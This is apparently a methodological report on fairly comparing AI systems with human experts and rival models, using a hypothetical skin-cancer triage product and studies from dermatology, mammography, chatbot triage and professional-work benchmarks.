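Restrictions less extreme than an 80-millisecond limit can also lower human scores. On a benchmark about small details in large images, Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The two tests differed in several ways, but some of the details were probably too small to see on a screen of fixed size. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit, using the same items, answer options and scoring for humans and models, and allowing people to zoom in when details matter. Dermatologists who can't enlarge a photograph are at a disadvantage if the software receives the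 full-resolution file.

Giving the doctors and the software the same information is harder, because a dermatologist in a clinic has more than a photograph to work from. If the company lets the doctors question and examine the patient, it learns if patients would get a better answer from the software or from a clinic visit. If it gives them only photographs, the comparison can still be fair, but the company has to limit its claim to reading photographs.

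Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took unusual care to match conditions in *TasteVal*, which tested how well AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems. Both had the same limits of 40 hours on a graphics processor and 120 hours in total. The same AI coding agent carried out their experiments and was not told whether a human or a model had proposed them. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

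Even so, the format seems to have suited the models better. An automated monitor rejected proposals that were too vague for the coding agent to carry out. It rejected an average of 5.6 proposals in the best human runs and 0.5 in those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Across all human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten processor hours than in the first ten, so people were apparently learning the format during the test. Rejected proposals used no processor time, which limits the disadvantage to people, but a practice round would have helped. Dermatologists should likewise get some practice photographs before the scored ones.

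A comparison can also favour the humans. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, and estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60%. The models had no discussion stage, so some of the 17-point gap may come from that difference in procedure.

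### Effort and expectations

A dermatologist who gets a flat fee for judging 1,000 photographs has a reason to hurry, and missing a melanoma in a test harms nobody. The company can pay a bonus for accuracy, divide the work into short sessions and include a few easy cases to check attention. Otherwise, the software may beat tired doctors who would have done better in their own clinics.

Doctors' expectations affect their answers too, and researchers disagree about whether to tell the doctors reading the images that a test set contains extra cases of disease. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists keeping readers unaware of how common the disease is in the test set as a feature of good design. In the breast ultrasound study, the researchers told readers that about half the lesions were malignant, so that an unexpectedly high share of cancers would not distort their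 judgement.

Doctors who know that half the cases are cancers may flag more of them than they would at work, while doctors who don't know may start with their usual habits and change them as they see more cancers. The software's cut-off stays the same throughout. The company should therefore report what it told the doctors, and include enough harmless moles to show whether the doctors raised more false alarms than usual.

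### Blind grading and a fixed plan

The people who decide whether an answer is correct should not know who gave it. They should also be separate from the dermatologists taking the test, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes for studies that use an expert panel as the reference standard. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but written output needs more care. In *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026), evaluators received anonymous reports in random order and scored each on six predefined dimensions. Graders may still recognise an AI by its style, so the company could ask them to guess who wrote each letter and could report how often they were right.

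The company should also set its analysis plan before anyone sees the results. The plan should name the main metric, the group of experts, the exclusion rules, the number of cases and how far the AI can fall short of the experts and still count as matching them. A company that can choose among five metrics and three groups of doctors afterwards has 15 chances to find a favourable comparison.

### Testing whether the system is no worse

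Suppose the software and one dermatologist classify the same 500 photographs. Both are right on 395 and wrong on 35. The software alone is right on 30, and the dermatologist alone on 40. The software's accuracy is therefore 85% and the dermatologist's is 87%.

Only the 70 cases on which one was right and the other wrong affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the software got right, *c* the number that only the dermatologist got right, and *n* the total, the difference and its standard error are:

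$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here *d* is −2 percentage points and the standard error is about 1.67 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about −5.3 to +1.3. Because it includes zero, the company could truthfully report "no significant difference" from the dermatologist, but this does not show that the two are equally good. With only 20 photographs, the company could probably have reported the same about much worse software.

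A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the company. Before the study, the company sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall it will accept, such as five points. The software passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −5. Here the lower end is −5.3, so the software fails.

If the company tests 1,000 photographs and finds the same rates, the measured difference is still −2 points, but the interval narrows to about −4.3 to +0.3. The software now passes because the interval excludes a shortfall of more than five points.

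| | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software right | 30 | 60 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 40 | 80 |
| Difference | −2 points | −2 points |
| 95% interval | −5.3 to +1.3 | −4.3 to +0.3 |
| Significant difference? | No | No |
| Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? | No | Yes |

The plan must also specify the confidence level, because it can change the result. In the same example, a 90% interval would put the lower end for 500 cases at about −4.7, and the test would pass instead of failing.

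The company can calculate in advance how many cases it needs. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives 80% as the usual minimum for a study's power, its chance of detecting the effect it is designed to detect. If the software is two points worse and the two disagree as often as here, the software would pass a test with 500 photographs about 43% of the time, and one with 1,000 about 72%. The company would need around 1,200 photographs to reach 80%, or about 440 if the two were equally accurate.

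A wider margin makes the study cheaper, so an assessor should ask the company to justify the margin on medical grounds. The company should apply the test to sensitivity as well as overall accuracy. A five-point margin on sensitivity would allow up to one additional missed melanoma in every 20, and only the melanomas in the test set would count towards the sample size.

### Treating the experts as a sample

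The calculation above treats the dermatologist as fixed, so the interval shows how much the result might change with different photographs, but not with a different dermatologist. It can support the claim "no worse than Dr Weber", but few customers would care about that claim.

Radiologists use the multi-reader multi-case study, a design the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends to device makers. Several readers judge the same cases, and the analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. In a fully crossed study, every reader sees every case, while in a split-plot study, each group of readers sees only part of the set. If the study compares reading with and without AI, each reader usually judges each case both ways, in random order and often at least a month apart to make them less likely to remember it.

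A simplified formula shows why the number of readers matters. If dermatologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s* and the company tests *R* of them, then:

$$SE^2 \approx SE_{\text{cases}}^2 + \frac{s^2}{R}$$

In the example with 1,000 photographs, the standard error due to the cases was about 1.2 points. If *s* is 4 points and the software is on average two points worse than four dermatologists, the interval runs from about −6.6 to +2.6, and the software fails the test that it passed against Dr Weber. It would still fail with an unlimited number of photographs, with the lower end at about −5.9, because four doctors are too few to estimate well how dermatologists in general perform. With 20 dermatologists and the original 1,000 photographs, the interval is about −4.9 to +0.9, and the software just passes.

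A full analysis would also allow for some doctors finding particular lesions difficult, and for the uncertainty in estimating *s* from a few people. The Singapore study cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers and cases in general, but four would be far too few in this example.

### When there is no single right answer

Some tasks have no biopsy to settle them. The triage software might rate how irregular a mole's border looks, and competent doctors could reasonably give different ratings. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether an AI model can replace a human rater on such a task. The method needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

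1. Set aside one doctor, and measure how closely that doctor's rating of each photograph matches the other doctors' ratings. Do the same for the model.
2. Calculate the share of photographs on which the model matches the others at least as well as the doctor does ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the doctor matches them at least as well as the model does ($\rho^h$). Ties count in both shares.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. If it is, the model beats that doctor.
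4. Repeat this for every doctor, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ works much like a non-inferiority margin, and the result can depend on it. Suppose that on 100 photographs the model is closer to the other doctors on 15, the doctor is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 when the raters are experts. At that value the model beats the doctor, even though the doctor was closer more often, but it would not with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1.

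Calderon and colleagues justify the higher allowance by the cost of experts' time. This makes sense for a researcher who needs thousands of labels, but an assessor has little reason to accept worse ratings of skin lesions because they are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to zero for claims that a model outperforms humans.

The method was tried on ten datasets with six models from 2024 and earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. In one dataset, six trained raters had scored melanoma-related features in images of skin lesions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters, while OpenAI's GPT-4o beat none. The models did well on colour but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, so passing on one feature is poor evidence that a model will pass on another.

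A company could abuse the method by choosing weak raters. Calderon and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how well the raters agreed, and to use a smaller $\varepsilon$ when agreement is low. A model that always gave the majority answer would also get the best possible result, even where the majority was wrong. The method is therefore a poor substitute for biopsy results when a company has them.

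The original method requires all raters to judge the same items, which can be hard to arrange with busy specialists. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws small panels of human ratings, replaces one rating in each with the model's, and tests whether agreement within the mixed panels is non-inferior to agreement within the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world setups.

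### The average expert or the best

The earlier discussion of pass marks left open whether a system should match the average expert or the best one. This choice matters a lot in TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each problem and used the best attempt as the baseline. They calculated a "compute multiplier", the processor time the baseline needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was significantly more efficient than the best attempts.

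The results for other models were less clear. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72, but its interval of 0.75 to 3.70 includes 1, so it may have been no better than the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, slightly below the best attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn give no multipliers against the average expert, but they report large differences between the human attempts, and a weaker baseline would raise the models' multipliers. If three experts need 20, 30 and 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 25, the model's multiplier is 0.8 against the best expert and 1.2 against the middle one, so whether it counts as better or worse than experts depends on which expert is the baseline.

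The best human result also depends on how many people take part. With 24 experts and eight problems, the TasteVal baseline was on average the best of three attempts, and the best of 30 would probably have been harder to beat. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model over six runs per problem but kept only the top human attempt, which may have been partly lucky. This makes Opus 5.5's success more convincing and Opus 4.8's slight shortfall harder to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify using a human figure that is neither the mean nor the same kind of measure as the model's.

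A panel is another possible comparator. If three dermatologists are each right on 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right on about 90%. The triage company could avoid much of the argument over which comparator to use by publishing every dermatologist's score beside the software's, along with the average. An assessor could then see how many of the 20 doctors the software beat.

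### The cost of good baselines

Developers may object that a fair comparison with experts is too expensive. In TasteVal, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, against $282 for one by Opus 5.5, so the 24 human attempts cost about $219,000. New models also come out faster than anyone can organise a new study of experts, and a small company may not be able to afford one.

The objection is weaker for the triage system, because judging a photograph is quick. If 20 dermatologists each spend a minute on each of 1,000 photographs, they need about 333 hours in total. At $119 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, this would cost about $40,000, plus recruitment and biopsy results. It is reasonable to expect a medical device company to spend that much on evidence for its main advertising claim.

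A company that can't afford a fair comparison with dermatologists can make a smaller claim. The AI Act does not require a comparison with humans, so the company could report the software's sensitivity and specificity against biopsy results and not mention dermatologists in its brochure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* likewise allows developers to omit a human baseline if they explain why and offer another point of reference.

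Companies could also share baselines. Kang and colleagues plan to release their participants' answers to all 960 questions, along with the experiment, so that others can test new models against the same people or collect comparable data. A medical association could similarly test dermatologists and let several companies use the results. But the baseline would only fit products that perform the same task on similar photographs, and the association would have to keep the test cases out of the companies' training data.

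Giving each reader only some of the items also saves money. In Kang and colleagues' main study, each participant answered only 240 of the 960 questions, but every question had at least four online answers under each viewing condition. If each of the 20 dermatologists judged a random 250 of the 1,000 photographs, every photograph would still get five readings on average, and the reading cost would fall to about $10,000. The interval would be somewhat wider, so the company would have to check beforehand that it could still pass with its chosen margin.

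## Does matching experts on a test predict results in use?

Suppose the triage company's software matches 20 dermatologists on 1,000 photographs in a well-designed comparison. General practitioners will then use it on patients, which is a different task in a different place. Researchers have followed some AI systems from tests like this into clinics and other workplaces. A few did about as well there as the tests had suggested. Others fell behind once doctors could examine the patient or ordinary people had to operate the system.

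### Tests on stored images

*Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019) reports a result that closely resembles the brochure's claim. The researchers trained a neural network on 12,378 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs taken through a skin microscope. They gave the same 100 new images to the network and 157 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals. On average, the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60%. With its cut-off set to the same sensitivity, the network had a specificity of 86.5%. It also outperformed the chief physicians, who had the highest specificity of any rank.

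The dermatologists' individual sensitivities ranged from 40% to 100%. The published percentages fit a test set of 20 melanomas and 80 other lesions, so each melanoma changed a doctor's sensitivity by five percentage points. The doctors may also have flagged more lesions than they would at work, because a false alarm in a test does not lead to an operation.

Few studies of that period allowed a direct comparison. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) reviewed 82 studies of medical images. Only 25 tested the AI on data from outside its development sample, and only 14 of those gave the AI and the clinicians the same cases. In those 14 studies, the AI was about as accurate as the clinicians, with a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% versus 86.4% and a pooled specificity of 92.5% versus 90.5%. The reviewers used the most accurate result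 from each study, which probably helped the AI, since developers often test several versions of a model.

### The same software in the clinic

Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks*, compared one skin cancer algorithm with doctors in two ways, using biopsied lesions from a hospital in Seoul. In a reading test, 44 dermatologists each judged 30 patients from photographs alone. The other comparison used the diagnoses that 65 physicians had written on biopsy request forms after examining the patients and taking their histories.

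| What the doctors had | Cases | Algorithm: sensitivity / specificity | Doctors: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 1,320 | 66.9% / 87.4% | 65.8% / 85.7% |
| The patient in the room | 10,426 | 62.7% / 90.0% | 70.2% / 95.6% |

The algorithm had only photographs in both comparisons, and its results were similar in each. The doctors did much better when they saw the patient in person. In the larger comparison, the algorithm raised about 920 false alarms and missed about 456 cancers, while the doctors raised about 405 false alarms and missed about 364 cancers. Different doctors took part in the two comparisons, so skill may explain some of the change, but the extra information probably explains much of it.

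In *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, Menzies, Sinz and colleagues tried two algorithms in clinics in Australia and Austria, on 172 suspicious lesions that were about to be biopsied or removed. The newer algorithm's diagnoses were about as accurate as specialists' and 21.5 percentage points more accurate than junior doctors'. The older algorithm had come out ahead in experimental studies, but in the clinic it was 11.6 points less accurate than the specialists.

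More such studies now exist for melanoma. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that enrolled patients as they came to clinics. Average sensitivity was 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, and specificity was about 75% for both. Brinker, who led the 2019 comparison, also co-wrote this review.

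These averages are a poor guide to any one product's accuracy, because the AI systems' sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Many of the studies also measured only the AI or only the dermatologists, so the averages partly compare results from different patients. In the three head-to-head studies, AI had higher specificity than the dermatologists but similar or lower sensitivity. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that dermatologists are cautious and recommend a biopsy when in doubt.

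In nine of the 11 studies, researchers also admitted only patients whose lesions were pigmented, arose from pigment cells or looked like possible melanomas. General practitioners see warts, cysts and insect bites too. According to Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, such selection probably makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, because many harmless lesions that are easy to recognise are left out. The triage company could therefore find that its software wrongly flags a smaller share of harmless lesions in general practice than in a specialist clinic, but misses a larger share of melanomas.

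Some software has kept its sensitivity in use. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes *PROVE-AI*, a study that tested an algorithm on 603 lesions from 435 patients. The researchers had set the cut-off in advance to reach a sensitivity of 95%, and the algorithm reached 96.8%. Its specificity was only 37.4%, so it flagged about 318 of the 508 lesions that were not melanomas. A doctor could treat a flag as one piece of information, but a clinic that biopsied every flagged lesion would perform hundreds of unnecessary procedures.

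An English hospital department had a similar experience with DERM, an AI system for urgent skin cancer referrals. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers its first three months there. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, against 88.5% for dermatologists who saw the patients face to face. But 46.5% of the lesions DERM flagged were cancers, compared with 62.1% of those the dermatologists flagged. Some of DERM's advantage in sensitivity may therefore come from a lower cut-off for flagging lesions. If nobody biopsied the lesions that both DERM and the dermatologist cleared, any cancers among them would be missing from both sensitivity figures.

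### From a test to a randomised trial

The evidence from breast screening is stronger because it comes from a randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them spot suspicious areas.

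The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This outcome doesn't depend on whether radiologists agree with the software, because missed cancers eventually become apparent. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, and AI met it because the whole confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, was below that limit. This rules out a large increase in missed cancers but doesn't prove a decrease.

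*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%.

Sensitivity in a screening trial is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if just as many women return later with cancer. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

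A radiologist also still read every mammogram in the trial, so it can't support a claim that the software could replace radiologists. Nor can it support a claim that another company's software would do as well. England has just started its own trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Trials like these are slow. The first woman joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results came out in January 2026.

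Colonoscopy is another field with good trial evidence. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors using such software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Much of the gain came from small adenomas, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

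### Members of the public using chatbots

A chatbot depends heavily on its user to describe the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined having the symptoms. Some consulted one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

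Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text. Many participants had left out important symptoms, and 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely began with an incomplete description. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and only a third of all suggestions were correct.

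The models were also inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and participants in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more had more chances to be right. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because participants and models each gave one answer. The gap there was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

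The study took place in 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. A model that asked good follow-up questions could plausibly recover much of the missing information, but only another study with real users could establish whether it does.

Bean and colleagues also tried two tests that didn't need human participants, and neither predicted how people would do. The models often scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did well on different scenarios than real people did, so a company could not have used the simulation to find the dangerous cases.

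### Doctors using AI advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate model. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning about written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These doctors had the whole case in writing, so missing information is less likely to explain their results than it was for the public. They may have consulted the model too little, or trusted their first idea over its answer.

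Less experienced users have gained more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, reports that students with a language model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, against 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a trial in which AI advice raised non-expert doctors' accuracy on skin tumours from 43.8% to 53.9%. The triage company's users are closer to these doctors than to experienced dermatologists, so this evidence is encouraging for its product.

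AI advice can also make doctors perform worse. Sánchez reports studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and even doctors with training in AI were misled. In a before-and-after study, doctors who had got used to AI in colonoscopy found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed. Similarly, if the software labels a doubtful mole "reassure", a general practitioner might not refer it, even if she would once have done so on instinct.

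Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing an AI alone measures something different from testing it together with its users. They would keep cheap standalone tests to screen out weak systems, use simulated users while developers refine the design, and test with real participants before deployment. They accept that tests with real participants are slow and expensive, and that people's results vary. They also warn that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias, and Bean and colleagues' failed simulation suggests the warning is justified.

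### Office tasks and freelance projects

Outside medicine, two tests of professional work published within weeks of each other differed widely on how close AI was to human experts. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons, which is close to parity.

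In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and had people judge whether the results were at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Scores have risen quickly since then. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

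Both tests count a tie as a success, so the difference in results comes mostly from the tasks. In GDPval, the model gets instructions and background files and usually has to produce something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects are longer on average, and many involve design, video or 3D models. The agent has to deliver everything the client ordered, and one unusable file can make the whole project fail.

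Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be acceptable, and an AI agent's errors on them are independent. If the agent gets each part right 70% of the time, it completes only about 3% of projects. At 90% per part, it completes about 35%. An agent can therefore look nearly as good as a professional on single tasks and still fail almost every full project, and a modest improvement on each part can greatly raise its project score.

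The example's number of parts and their independence are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the triage software. Its advice helps a patient only if the doctor takes a usable photograph, the software grades it correctly, the doctor follows the advice and the patient attends the appointment. Matching dermatologists on stored photographs is evidence only about the grading step.

Neither benchmark covers work in which the client answers questions or changes the order halfway through, and neither tests professionals working with an AI.

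### Rare errors behind equal averages

Experts and AI systems with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. A dermatologist and triage software might each miss ten melanomas in 100, a sensitivity of 90%. If the dermatologist misses mostly thin, early ones and the software misses several thick ones, relying on the software could lead to more deaths.

Menzies and colleagues' study shows how easily an average can hide serious errors. Besides diagnosing suspicious lesions, the doctors and algorithms decided whether to dismiss, biopsy or monitor 5,696 lesions on 66 high-risk patients. The better algorithm's decisions were about half a percentage point less accurate than the specialists'. But 18 of the lesions were malignant, so an algorithm that dismissed every cancer could still have been 99.7% accurate. This matters to the triage company because its software also recommends what to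 do next, and most of the moles it assesses will be harmless.

A test may also be too small to reveal a rare error. If software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 cases, a test with 100 cases has less than a 10% chance of showing one. A company would need about 3,000 representative cases without such a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

A company can learn more from the errors it observes by grading their severity. Gommers and colleagues reported the type of interval cancers as well as the number. The group screened with AI had 38 at stage T2 or above, which generally means larger tumours, and the other group had 48. The researchers presented these counts as a description and not as proof of a difference, but they give some reassurance that the AI did not prevent many minor misses while adding a few dangerous ones.

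### When a test understates the system

A system that only matches experts on a test could also outperform them at work. Experts taking a test know that someone will mark their answers, and they can often choose a quiet hour for it. At work they get tired and face interruptions, and Sánchez notes that these conditions and heavy caseloads reduce vigilance. Software gives the same answer to the same photograph no matter how long it has been running.

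Han and colleagues found the opposite, with their doctors doing better in the clinic than doctors did in the reading test. Fatigue and information about the patient probably both affect accuracy, and which matters more depends on the job. A radiologist reading hundreds of screening mammograms gains little from meeting the patient and may well lose concentration. A dermatologist who can touch the lesion and ask about its history gains more. This difference may partly explain why AI has done so well in mammography.

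The experts in a test may also be better than the people who do the job now. Menzies and colleagues' newer algorithm matched specialists but clearly outperformed junior doctors. In the triage software's case, general practitioners do the job now.

To find out whether the software improves on their decisions, the company could randomly assign general practices to work with or without it, then count the melanomas that doctors later diagnose in patients who had been reassured. This would be equivalent to counting interval cancers, but it would need many patients. If one in 50 photographed lesions is a melanoma and one in ten melanomas is missed, there would be 20 missed melanomas per 10,000 patients. MASAI had roughly 80 to 90 interval cancers in each group and only just met its 20% margin. To collect about 90 missed melanomas in each group, the company would need about 45,000 patients per group,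 plus more to allow for differences between practices. A small company would probably have to accept a wider margin or share the trial with a health service that also wants the answer.

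## What does a comparison with other models show?

Most small companies cannot run a trial with 90,000 patients, but a comparison with other models needs only the rival software and a set of labelled photographs. The triage company could use one to support its claim that the software "beats competing models", or to argue that its accuracy matches the state of the art. It could also find photographs on which several good models disagree, and treat the advice on those patients as less reliable. Each use needs its own evidence, because the top-ranked software can still be too weak to sell, and models that agree can all be wrong.

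### Ranking two models on the same cases

Suppose the company's software and a rival's classify the same 1,000 photographs. Both are right on 795, and both are wrong on 105. Only the company's software is right on 55, and only the rival's is right on 45. The company's software therefore scores 85%, and the rival's scores 84%.

The formula used earlier to compare the software with a single dermatologist also works for two models. It gives a standard error of about one point, so the 95% interval for the one-point lead runs from about −1 to +3, and the company can't rule out that the rival is slightly better.

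If the company had only the two totals, the interval would be wider, from about −2.2 to +4.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain from comparing answers case by case:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The same cases tend to be hard for different models, so the covariance between two models' scores is usually positive, and the difference between the scores is less noisy than it would be if they were independent. For the same reason, a leaderboard with one error bar per model can mislead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the uncertainty depends on which two models are compared, so a single bar per model cannot show it for every pair.

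McNemar's test gives a yes-or-no answer from the cases that only one model got right. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here the result is 9² / 100, or 0.81, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes, treats each of the 100 split cases as a fair coin toss. A hundred such tosses would split at least as unevenly as 55 to 45 about 37% of the time. The company's software would have to win at least 61 of the 100 cases for its lead to be significant. If the software really is one point better and the two models split as often as they did here, the company would need about 7,800 photographs for an 80% chance of showing a significant lead.

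Small leads are often not statistically significant. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% of 268 research questions correctly and Google's Gemini Flash answered 18.4%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.243). Claude's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant.

A ranking of many models also involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, a 5% test would on average find about two differences. When Chandrahas corrected for this, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were no longer significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and a question-by-question analysis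 might have confirmed more of the gaps.

Related cases can also make a result look more certain than it is. If the 1,000 photographs show only 300 patients, the company has less evidence than it would from 1,000 different patients. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. Chatbots add further noise because they may answer the same question differently on each run. In an example of Miller's, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true interval would be twice as wide as the published one.

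### Unequal test conditions

These calculations assume that both models were tested on the same photographs under the same conditions. A rival's published score usually comes from different photographs, so the company should run the rival's software itself. Even then, it may unintentionally favour its own product, because its engineers know which image size and cropping suit their software and may leave the rival's on its default settings. The two products may also have different cut-offs, so the company should compare their false alarms at the same sensitivity.

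For language models, the wording of the prompt, access to web search, the number of attempts and the program that grades the answers can all change the score. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a grading program had misread answers from models that gave long responses. Correcting it changed the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 26 points, and the accuracy of the models tested by five points on average. Many leaderboard positions depend on gaps of a point or two. Chandrahas notes that the published MMLU table does not show whether one team ran all nine models or copied some scores from the companies that made them.

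The company should also include a baseline, a simple method that any new product ought to beat. For skin lesions, this might be a rule based on the patient's age, the size of the mole and whether it has changed. If the rule scores 84%, the software's 85% is unimpressive, however many rival products the software beats. In Chen's study, a program that learned to choose the most suitable of 15 language models for each question scored 90.6%, only slightly better than the 90.1% scored by always using the best single model.

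### Publishing only the best result

A company can also gain a lead by testing many versions and publishing one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale gives model A this chance of beating model B:

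$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

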